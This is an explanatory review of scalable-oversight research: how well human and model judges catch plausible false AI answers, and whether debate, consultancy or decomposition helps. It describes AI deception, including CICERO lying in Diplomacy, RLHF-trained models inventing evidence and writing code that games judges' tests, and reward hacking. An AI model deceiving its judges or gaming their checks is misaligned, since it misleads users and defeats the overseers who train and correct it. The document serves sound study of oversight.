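# How well people detect plausible falsehoods in AI answers, and whether debate or decomposition helps

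## The question, the vocabulary and how detection is measured

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, now answer many questions that their users could not answer themselves. Some of the answers are false, and some of those are as believable as true ones. Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how a person or a weaker model can supervise a more knowledgeable or capable model. Much of this research is about how often people notice that an answer is wrong, and whether they notice more often with the help of a debate between two models, a breakdown of the question into smaller ones, or a written list of objections.

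A clear case comes from mathematics. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a set of ten research questions they had solved but not yet released solutions to. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and posted its proofs on February 14. According to Scientific American, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that he and his colleagues thought six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at "at least five". The company had at first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and others analysed the proof.

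Problem 2 is to determine whether a single function W has a certain property for every member of a large family of mathematical objects. Paul Nelson, who set it, described how models went wrong in the organisers' own trials. In some runs the model built a different W for each object, which is a much easier task with a well-known solution. In the best run ChatGPT 5.2 Pro chose a suitable W and correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then justified that last step with a "standard" existence result whose required condition never holds. The proof that OpenAI submitted was separate from these trials, and its error may lie elsewhere. A careful reader from outside the specialty could easily accept an argument like the one in the best run, because the reduction is sound and the false step looks like a routine citation.

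Newer systems make similar errors. In the second round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions from four systems. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed. The referees repeatedly complained that solutions covered the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by citing papers that do not contain the result.

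A plausible falsehood is a false answer that a given judge finds about as believable as a true one. The definition depends on the judge, since Nelson could find the false step and most readers could not. The falsehood need not be intended to deceive. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots available in May 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all without web search) for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title that a computer scientist might have written.

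### What a wrong verdict does

An undetected falsehood harms the user who acts on it. Less obviously, it also does harm through training, because developers use verdicts on a model's answers to shape the next version.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate a new output, and then adjust the first model over many rounds towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Human ratings are expensive. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the ratings instead, but these are brittle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that developers rely on human or model ratings most in fields where no program can check the answer, such as creative writing or the design of experiments.

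If raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training rewards whatever sounds true. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the central weakness of RLHF for supervising models that know more than their raters. It can lead to reward hacking, in which a model in training gets better verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. A poor marking scheme can also reward the wrong behavior, even if the judge makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that guessing is the best policy on a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

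Elasky and colleagues argue that a judge does more damage in training by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one, because the first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. This seems right for occasional mistakes. But a judge who habitually rejects correct but unfamiliar arguments may do more harm than this suggests, by steering the model towards familiar ones.

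### The vocabulary, on one exam question

The definitions are easier to follow with a simpler question than Nelson's. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people consult a chatbot while they answered exam questions. One question asked which form of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White: laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, or a mix of laissez-faire and democratic. The participant sensibly cleared the conversation between queries and put single options to the chatbot as true-or-false statements. The chatbot rejected "laissez-faire", adding that the democratic group had been the most productive, and then rejected "authoritarian" too. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer key gives "authoritarian".

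The participant here is the judge, the person or weaker model that must decide whether an answer is correct. The key's "authoritarian" is the gold label, the trusted answer researchers use to score the judge's verdict. The participant made a false acceptance by accepting "democratic", which many papers call a false positive. If the chatbot had proposed "authoritarian" and the participant had rejected it, that would have been a false rejection.

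Gold labels may also be wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions. A GPT-4 model had got 80% of these questions wrong according to the exam's key. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician's answer matched the key, and the researchers set those questions aside. Perhaps both clinicians were wrong, perhaps the key was, or perhaps the mostly British-trained doctors and the American exam differ on good practice. Selecting questions that a model gets wrong tends to bring in faulty keys as well as hard questions.

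An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure that gives the judge help or information before the verdict. Suppose the judge has never heard of the 1939 experiment and must decide between "democratic" and "authoritarian".

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one of the two answers. The experimenter assigns it the wrong answer about half the time. The judge may question the consultant but hears from nobody else. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for its own answer, which for the 2022 chatbot was "democratic".

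In debate, one model argues for the answer "democratic" and another for "authoritarian". Each attacks the other's case, and the judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. Elasky and colleagues use a looser form, in which one model proposes an answer and a critic can agree or object.

Decomposition splits the question into smaller ones that the judge, or a model, can answer or check separately. For a question about an experiment, these might be which groups the experimenters compared, how they measured work, and how much work each group did. A smaller question that is still too hard can be split again. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, a training method based on this principle that combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question.

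A critique is a written list of alleged flaws in an answer. A good critique of the answer "democratic" could have pointed out that the chatbot's first description of the experiment mentioned cooperation, initiative and satisfaction but not output, and that its later replies named two different styles as the most productive. A bad critique would list something that is not wrong, as model-written critiques sometimes do. The judge may also reject "democratic" for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues observe that most experiments score only whether the judge accepts or rejects the answer, so a correct rejection gets full credit even if the judge never found the actual flaw.

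### Sandwiching

These protocols are meant to help when nobody knows the right answer, but researchers need to know it to test them. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental method. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the technique being tested to try to get reliable work from the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the technique and repeat the process.

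In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or opening a medical text. The model has been trained on much medical research, but also on much debunked research and amateur opinion. If a technique passes such tests on many tasks, at the first attempt and without correction from the experts, that would be some evidence that it will also work where no expert is available. It would not be proof, because going from a model that is better than the non-experts to one that is better than everyone is still an extrapolation.

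Most studies simplify the design. In a first trial that gave encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues used exam questions with known answers in place of experts. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, which removed one of the real difficulties, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to trust. Another common shortcut is to create the gap in expertise artificially. Michael and colleagues asked questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not, a set-up known as information asymmetry. A debater can then help by quoting the right passage. A judge who can already see the whole problem, such as a piece of code or a proof, needs a different kind of help, so success in one setting may not carry over to the other.

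### Why overall accuracy misleads

Many experiments report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Take 100 answers from a model, of which 75 are right, and a judge who accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. On average the verdicts come out like this:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 10 | 25 |
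| Total | 82.5 | 17.5 | 100 |

The judge's accuracy is 67.5 plus 10, or 77.5%, while someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score 75%. Of the 82.5 answers the judge accepted, 15 are false, so a user who trusts the accepted answers will be wrong 18% of the time, compared with 25% if every answer were accepted.

The same judge also gets very different scores on different mixes of answers. If half of the answers are wrong, accuracy drops to 65% and 40% of the accepted answers are false. Accuracy rises to 87.5% if only 5% of the answers are wrong, but accepting every answer would score 95%.

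These rates are plausible. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an automated grader for teaching videos, human experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the grader's output and raised a false alarm on 10% of its correct output. The experts expressed disagreement much more often than they revised their own ratings, so the result depends on which of the two counts as detection. Automated judges can be just as lenient. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. The judge passed 39.9% of the episodes that people had failed, and failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. On a separate question, whether the agent had followed company policy, the study's four evaluators agreed with the human labels at rates between 0.595 and 0.672, while a rule that always answered "compliant" scored 0.688.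 The differences are within the noise, but none of the evaluators did visibly better than that rule.

One remedy is to report false acceptances and false rejections separately, and another is to use macro-F1, as Elasky and colleagues do. For each class of answer, right or wrong, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts for that class that were correct with the share of answers in that class that the judge identified. F1 = 2c / (2c + f + m), where c is the number of correct verdicts in the class, f is the number of answers wrongly put into it and m is the number missed. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores. In the example above, F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0.47 for wrong ones, an average of 0.66. A judge who accepts everything also scores 0.86 on right answers but zero on wrong ones, an average of 0.43. The difference is 2.5 points in accuracy but 0.23 in macro-F1,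 all of it from the wrong answers.

A change in strictness can also look like a change in skill. Psychologists separate sensitivity, how well a judge tells right answers from wrong, from the criterion, how much persuading the judge needs before accepting an answer. Suppose the judge in the example becomes stricter but no more sensitive, and accepts only 30% of wrong answers. On the usual textbook model (two bell curves of equal width), acceptance of right answers falls to about 69%. Accuracy then drops from 77.5% to about 69.5%, although the share of falsehoods among accepted answers also falls, from 18% to about 13%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a shift of this kind in models that checked the work of other models. Across 4,551 judgments, elaborate accounts of the procedure behind a piece of work made susceptible checkers confidently reject correct work, but did not make checkers miss more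 errors.

Some experiments ask the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument. A judge at 50% scores −1. A judge who is 90% confident scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong, so an unsure judge scores better on average by reporting that doubt than by claiming high confidence.

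### The comparisons a protocol must win

A protocol is worth using only if judges do better with it than without it. This is usually easy to achieve, because sandwiching experiments use tasks chosen to be hard for unaided judges, and any access to a better-informed model may help.

A protocol should also beat accepting all of the model's answers. If a judge scores 70% alone and 74% with the protocol, but the model is right 75% of the time, the judge would have done better to accept every answer. Readers cannot make this comparison when a study leaves out the model's own score.

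Finally, a protocol with several models or several steps needs to beat a single adviser, which is what most people already have. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* likens a user who reviews one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who simply believes it scores 50%, however capable the model is. A debate may beat that baseline mainly because the baseline is so low, and Elasky and colleagues prefer open consultancy for this reason. Michael and colleagues defend the assigned version as a deliberate worst case that represents a model that has learned to argue for falsehoods. The open version looks like the fairer comparison for today's ordinary assistants, though the assigned one may be closer for a model that one has reason to distrust. In either case, the single adviser needs as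 much room to argue as two debaters have together, so Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's limits on argument and quotation.

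## When a false statement cannot be told from a true one

A chatbot's wrong answer may be a mistake, a guess or something like a lie. The judge usually has only the text, which may be identical in all three cases. Philosophers distinguish these cases mainly by what the speaker believes and intends, which the judge cannot see.

### Lying and deceiving

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a person lies when they tell someone something they believe is false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he thinks the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there, so the prisoner lied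 without deceiving them about where the man was.

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can therefore lie without deceiving anyone. A child who falsely says she has no homework has lied even if nobody believes her.

True statements can also deceive. In one standard example, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies that her ex-boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering, and a judge who only checks whether each sentence is true will miss it.

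Both definitions face counterexamples. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who cheated but denies it to a dean because he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. The student does not intend the dean to believe him, so he seems to lie without trying to deceive anyone, although some philosophers reply that he is not lying because he is not really vouching for his statement. In another example, Michael does not know a bridge's condition but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and it turns out to be dangerous. The traditional definition does not count this as deception, because Michael never believed that the bridge was unsafe. Under Carson's revised definition, it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the claim to be true. The bridge example matters more for AI, since a chatbot may well produce a claim without having anything like a belief about it.

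### Definitions made for AI systems

Whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions is controversial, so several authors have tried to define deception without them. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. Its clearest example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form and betray alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. In another game, after a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

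Park and colleagues distinguish deception from confabulation, in which a chatbot invents a fact by accident. This distinction is hard to maintain. Their examples of deception include models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, because they were trained to imitate human text. If imitating text counts as pursuing an outcome other than truth, so does seeking a high score on a test that rewards guessing, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain many invented facts. The false dissertation titles that chatbots gave Kalai would then arguably be deception too. Park and colleagues could answer that one invented title is not a systematic pattern, but a judge who sees only one answer cannot check for a pattern.

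Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also define deception by the false beliefs it causes, and concede that this is broader than the ordinary meaning, which requires intent. They reserve "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output when they have an incentive to, but produce deceptive output when the incentives favor it. This suggests testing a system by changing the incentives and seeing whether its answers change. The test needs many runs under controlled conditions, so it suits a researcher better than a user.

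Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception without reference to the system's goals. Under this definition, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the hearer's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think. Suppose she gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and would endorse 70% under those conditions. A statement that lowers her estimate to 40% is deceptive. A statement that raises it to 95% is also deceptive, even if the claim is true, because her estimate is then 25 points away instead of 20.

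Tarsney's account covers paltering (misleading someone with true statements) without requiring anyone to decide what a model believes or wants. But the semi-ideal conditions do not guarantee that the hearer reasons well. If she would still reach a false conclusion about a vaccine after reading everything about it, a true statement that moves her away from that conclusion counts as deceptive. Tarsney deliberately does not require good reasoning, so that developers cannot use the definition to justify misleading people for their own good. He also estimates that measuring even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work.

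A more basic objection is that an account of deception based on effects counts almost every output as deceptive about something. A chatbot that says that water boils at 100 °C leaves many readers more confident that this is true in Denver, where the boiling point is about 95 °C. Requiring the system to mislead knowingly does not help much, because a highly capable system could predict many of these side effects. The account seems to need a condition about motive. A teacher who gives a class a simplified model of the atom as a first step may cause exactly the same false beliefs as one who wants to manipulate the class, but most people would call only the second a deceiver.

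Tarsney's definition can answer part of this objection because it applies to one question at a time. When a judge has to decide whether a particular answer is correct, side effects on other beliefs do not matter to the verdict. This reply is weaker for open-ended advice, where nobody has specified the question, and it does not distinguish between the two teachers.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a third kind of speaker, the bullshitter, who cares only whether a statement serves a purpose, not whether it is true, and may well say true things. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. Michael, in the bridge example, may be a bullshitter. Language models seem likely to be bullshitters, because training them to produce likely or highly rated text rewards truth only when it makes the text likelier or better rated.

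Some experiments are evidence against the view that models are wholly indifferent to truth. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026, working paper) reviews studies that use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In one of these studies, Yang, Sun and Buzsaki (2024) prompted models either to answer honestly or to lie. When the models lied, the internal patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the final stages of processing. Replacing the "lying" patterns with "honest" ones made the models answer honestly. However, probes may detect something that usually goes with truth, such as social acceptability, rather than truth itself.

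Thormann's own proposal brings the speaker's mind back in a reduced form. A "generalised" belief or desire is any internal state that does the job of one in guiding flexible behavior. Even a thermostat has both, since it combines a measured temperature with a target. A system strategically deceives someone if three things hold:

- Its behavior causes the person to believe something false.
- It has the generalised belief that the claim is false.
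- The behavior results from a generalised desire that the person believe the claim, together with a generalised belief that the behavior will bring this about.

A thermostat fails this test because it has no states that track what anyone else believes.

Thormann objects to behavioral definitions such as Tarsney's mainly because they count honest mistakes as deception. Suppose many forum posts falsely claim that a seahorse emoji exists, and a model trained on those posts represents the claim as true. It tells a user that the emoji exists and links to one of the posts as proof. The user ends up further from the truth, so the statement is deceptive under Tarsney's definition. Thormann would call it an error, which matches ordinary usage better.

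Thormann also argues, mainly as a reason to study a model's internals, that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside. The argument draws on Adam Jermyn's 2022 warning that above some level of deceptive skill we should stop trusting experiments on a model's behavior, because a deceptive model could produce any result they show. However, nobody has yet established that language models have the states Thormann's definition requires. Researchers using probes have found that models represent the beliefs of characters in a story, but it is not clear whether models represent the effects of their own output on a reader, or use such representations to mislead. Tarsney would reply that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Thormann agrees, but holds that strategic deception is a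 better sign of such ability than misleading statements in general.

Researchers who score transcripts disagree on whether deception requires evidence of intent. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, counts a statement as deceptive if it conflicts with the facts supplied to the auditors or claims more certainty than those facts support. It does not require evidence of intent because "intent is not identified from the transcript". The scoring guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not count a factual or reasoning error as deceptive without evidence of deliberate misleading. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself "considers false". An invented citation could therefore count as deception in the first study and as an ordinary error in the other two, so their rates of deception are not directly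 comparable.

If a judge only has to accept or reject an answer, the choice of definition matters less than whether false answers look different from true ones.

### The Stoics and the Academics

Ancient philosophers long disputed whether true impressions can be told from false ones. Zeno of Citium, who founded the Stoic school around 300 BC, held that some impressions guarantee their own truth. Such an impression comes from a real thing, represents it accurately, and is of a kind that could not have come from anything else. The Stoics held that a wise person accepts only impressions like these and so never holds a false belief.

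Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy and turned it towards scepticism, attacked the last condition by arguing that for any true impression there could be a false one exactly like it. Cicero's *Academica* gives the stock examples, including twins, eggs, and the marks that one signet ring leaves in several pieces of wax. The Stoics replied that no two things are exactly alike and that training reveals the differences. They said that some poultry keepers on the island of Delos could look at an egg and tell which hen had laid it. The Academics answered that a difference is no use to someone who cannot detect it.

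In another story, King Ptolemy served the Stoic Sphaerus pomegranates made of wax. Sphaerus was fooled, and the king said he had accepted a false impression. Sphaerus replied that he had accepted only that it was reasonable to think they were pomegranates. This is a good answer, but it gives up the claim to certainty, much as a judge does by reporting a probability instead of a verdict.

Carneades, a later head of the Academy, gave the more practical advice to act on the most persuasive impression and test it further when there is time. A man who sees a coil in a dark room may take it for a snake. He sees that it does not move, then prods it with a stick before deciding that it is a rope. Prodding gives him a new observation that helps him tell the two apart, because a snake would probably react differently from a rope, but it does not make his first glimpse any more reliable.

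### The best accuracy a judge can reach

Probability theory makes the Academics' point precise. Let *e* stand for everything the judge observes about an answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is true after seeing *e* are

P(true | e) / P(false | e) = [P(true) / P(false)] × [P(e | true) / P(e | false)].

The last factor compares how often true and false answers produce that evidence. If they produce it equally often, the factor is 1 and the odds do not change. In that case, a judge who knows that 75% of a model's answers are right should still give an answer a 75% chance of being right after reading it, no matter how persuasive it is.

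Usually the evidence differs a little between the two cases, and the size of the difference limits how well any judge can do. Suppose half of the answers are true. The best possible judge looks at *e* and picks whichever verdict makes it more likely. This judge's accuracy is half the sum, over every possible *e*, of the larger of P(e | true) and P(e | false). The larger of two numbers *a* and *b* is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, and each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the sum simplifies to

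best accuracy = (1 + D)/2, where D = ½ Σ |P(e | true) − P(e | false)|.

D is the total variation distance between what the judge sees when answers are true and when they are false. It is 0 if the two cases look the same, which leaves the judge at 50% accuracy, and 1 if they never overlap, which allows 100%.

As an illustration, suppose a judge knows nothing about a subject and can only notice whether an answer names a source. Say that 80% of true answers do, and 70% of false ones. Now suppose that an assistant opens each source and reports whether it supports the claim, and that this happens for 80% of true answers but only 30% of false ones. For 100 answers, half of them true, the numbers are:

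| What the judge sees | True answers | False answers | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: names a source | 40 | 35 | Accept |
| Alone: names no source | 10 | 15 | Reject |
| With help: source supports the claim | 40 | 15 | Accept |
| With help: no supporting source | 10 | 35 | Reject |

Alone, the judge gets at most 40 + 15 = 55 verdicts out of 100 right, even after thinking harder about the first cue. With help, the maximum is 40 + 35 = 75. The formula gives the same results, since D is 0.1 without help and 0.5 with it.

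The assistant improves accuracy less when true answers are more common. When 75% of the answers are true, the unaided judge does best by accepting everything, which gives 75% accuracy, because even answers without a source are more often true than false. The assistant raises the maximum accuracy to only 77.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 20. However, the share of falsehoods among accepted answers drops from 25% to about 11%.

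More time helps if the reader uses it to find more evidence. Ten independent cues, each as weak as the first, would together allow about 65% accuracy. But real cues are rarely independent. A fluent answer tends to be confident and well organised too, so noticing all three qualities may add little to noticing one.

The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that the judge knows how often each cue appears in true and false answers and can work out everything that follows from the evidence. People who have never seen trusted answers in a field cannot directly learn which cues to rely on. A mathematical proof is on the page in full, so a valid proof and a flawed one always differ in what the reader sees. D is therefore 1 and an ideal judge would never be wrong, but an actual reader may do no better than chance.

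A difference between a true statement and a false one helps a judge only if the judge can find it with the time and skill available. Someone deciding whether 8,051 is prime may need several minutes, but someone told that it is 83 × 97 can check this in seconds. The number's factors were fixed all along, but the second person has much less to compute. Cryptography depends on the same difference in effort at a larger scale, because a computer can multiply two very large primes in an instant, while nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

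Whether a false statement can be told from a true one therefore depends on who is judging, as when Paul Nelson spotted a misapplied result in ChatGPT's *First Proof* attempt. As the Stoics argued, a trained judge can find differences that others miss, but the Academics were right that this does not help the others.

A lie and an honest error with the same wording give the judge the same evidence, because Bayes' rule does not depend on the speaker's intentions. Over many answers, lies and errors may still differ, because a deceiver can choose falsehoods that pass the judge's test. Suppose a model learns to attach a genuine but irrelevant source to every false answer, worded so that the assistant reports it as support. A judge who still accepts every answer with reported support will judge 80% of true answers correctly and none of the false ones. On an even mix, that is 40% accuracy, which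 is worse than tossing a coin. Reward hacking could produce the same result without any intention to deceive.

An oversight protocol can therefore help only by changing what the judge sees or can work out from it. Tarsney proposes two such measures. Publishers would disclose which model wrote a text, the prompt, and the full unedited output, and a separate AI system would add context to misleading statements. Users could also ask the model whether a day of research would change their minds, an idea Tarsney takes from Owain Evans and colleagues. The reply is useful only if it tends to differ between true and false claims. Tarsney doubts that this would be reliable, because users may not think to ask, and a capable system might discourage the question or answer it misleadingly.

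The same condition applies to debate. If an opponent raises equally convincing objections to true and false answers, the judge has more to read but D does not change. An ideal judge could ignore the extra material, but a real one may be swayed by it and do worse than without the debate.

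## Experiments in which people judge a single AI answer

The simplest way to check an AI answer is for one person to judge it with nobody arguing the other side. Most chatbot users are in this position. Some judges only read the answer, while others also question the model or search the web.

### Human lie detection as a reference point

Psychologists have long studied a related task, in which people watch, hear or read a statement and say whether it is a lie. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges who had no special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the false ones.

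Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014) proposes that people believe so much because they presume a speaker is honest until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts. This usually works well, because most statements are honest. A judge with Bond and DePaulo's average rates would score about 60% if nine statements in ten were true. Levine also argues that when people catch a lie, they usually do so later, from outside evidence such as a document or a confession, and seldom by watching the speaker.

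People trying to spot a liar often look for signs of strain, such as averted eyes, hesitation or a change of voice. These are weak evidence even in people, and a model's text has none of them. A liar has to invent a story and keep it consistent while worrying about being caught, but a language model writes a false date as smoothly as a true one. Liars also tend to give fewer details, but this may be less useful for judging AI answers because models can produce invented details as easily as real ones. Judges in lie-detection experiments also decide whether a speaker is sincere, whereas judges of an AI answer have to decide whether it is correct.

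The habit of believing by default probably does carry over to AI answers, and so does Levine's point about outside evidence.

### Reading an answer and rating it

Surveys cannot measure how often people miss falsehoods, because people can only report the ones they noticed. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 chatbot users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds said they had come across a hallucination (a falsehood that a model makes up), and more than half of these said they had recognized it by the poor quality of the content. The survey could not count well-written falsehoods that users had accepted as true.

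Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, measured detection directly. They had a 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one correct, one subtly false and one blatantly false. For a question about the sun's color as seen from space, the correct answer was white, the subtly false one was "a pale violet hue", and the blatantly false one was neon green, which space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. Each of 419 Americans rated 18 answers, six of each kind, on a five-point scale from completely inaccurate to completely accurate.

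Participants correctly judged 72% of the correct answers, 53% of the blatant falsehoods and 29% of the subtle ones. The average rating of a subtle falsehood was 3.2, just above the middle of the scale, so some participants who missed one were probably unsure rather than convinced it was true. The typical participant finished the session in about 16 minutes, or less than a minute per answer.

Half of the participants also saw a warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information. They detected 32% of subtle falsehoods and 57% of blatant ones, compared with 25% and 48% among participants who saw no warning. The warning did not lower ratings of correct answers, so it helped people tell false answers from correct ones. It made no significant difference to how often people clicked "like" on false answers, which matters if developers use those clicks as training feedback.

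These rates may not apply to ordinary use. Two thirds of the answers were false, far more than a typical user sees, and the model had been asked to write the false ones. Errors a model makes without being asked could be easier or harder to spot.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged whether factual claims were true. Some read ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with its explanation, and others read passages found by a search system. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who read explanations were faster. But they tended to follow the explanation when it was wrong. A fluent explanation therefore helps when the model is right and does harm when it is wrong, a difference that matters for oversight and that average accuracy does not show.

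Si and colleagues also gave people two explanations, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. This made them rely less on wrong explanations, but they did not do significantly better than people with search results. People given both search results and explanations did no better than people given search results alone.

### Judges short of time, before and after RLHF

Nahar's participants rated falsehoods that the researchers had requested. Ordinary training might make a model's own errors more convincing, which would be more worrying. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from the same models before and after RLHF.

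The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about texts of several thousand words. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could look at the text. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote themselves. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests (34 on average).

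For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For the programming task, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This was a reasonable approximation of how judges worked, since in a pilot study they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

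Training barely improved the models' correctness. Judges nevertheless approved more of their answers, by 6 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the Arena one and 14.3 on programming. Their mistakes changed as follows:

| Task and reward | Share of verdicts that were wrong, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
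| Reading, Arena reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions.

The judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. On programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4 points. Approving more correct programs would have reduced mistakes, so if the share of correct programs stayed about the same, nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. The same calculation for the task-specific reading model suggests that judges approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones.

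Judges put slightly more effort into checking programs from the trained model, spending longer on them (558 seconds, against 540) and writing more tests. Even so, most individual judges got worse at evaluating answers, including nine of the ten programmers.

The judges' comments and the answers help to explain what had changed. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which let judges tell that it was wrong. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In one argument, about whether open-access publishing would bring publishers more money, it invented passages full of economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which were the kind the model had learned to pass. In one pair of wrong programs,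 the one written after training passed every test that the judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the one written before training.

The experiment's design partly explains the programming result. The judges wrote simple tests, and the training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, so I would expect almost any model trained that way to produce programs that look better than they are. The Arena result is more striking because nobody designed that reward to imitate a hurried reader of long stories, and many developers use similar data.

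The experiment shows that training on imperfect human feedback can unintentionally make errors harder to catch. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled judges far less often. The experiment does not show how judges would have done with unlimited time, and the models were small even for 2024 (7 billion parameters).

### Talking with the model

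A judge who can question the model might do better than one who only reads its answer. Bowman and colleagues tested this in a 2022 sandwiching trial with a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. Participants answered 100 four-option questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test set, and another answered QuALITY questions with five minutes for each.

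| | Person alone | Best result from model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Reading questions (QuALITY) | 49% | 67% | 77% |

On both tasks, people using the chatbot did better than unaided people and better than the chatbot alone. They developed sensible ways of questioning it. Several asked it for facts and definitions before showing it the whole question, so that a confident wrong answer would not influence them too early. On the reading questions, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real.

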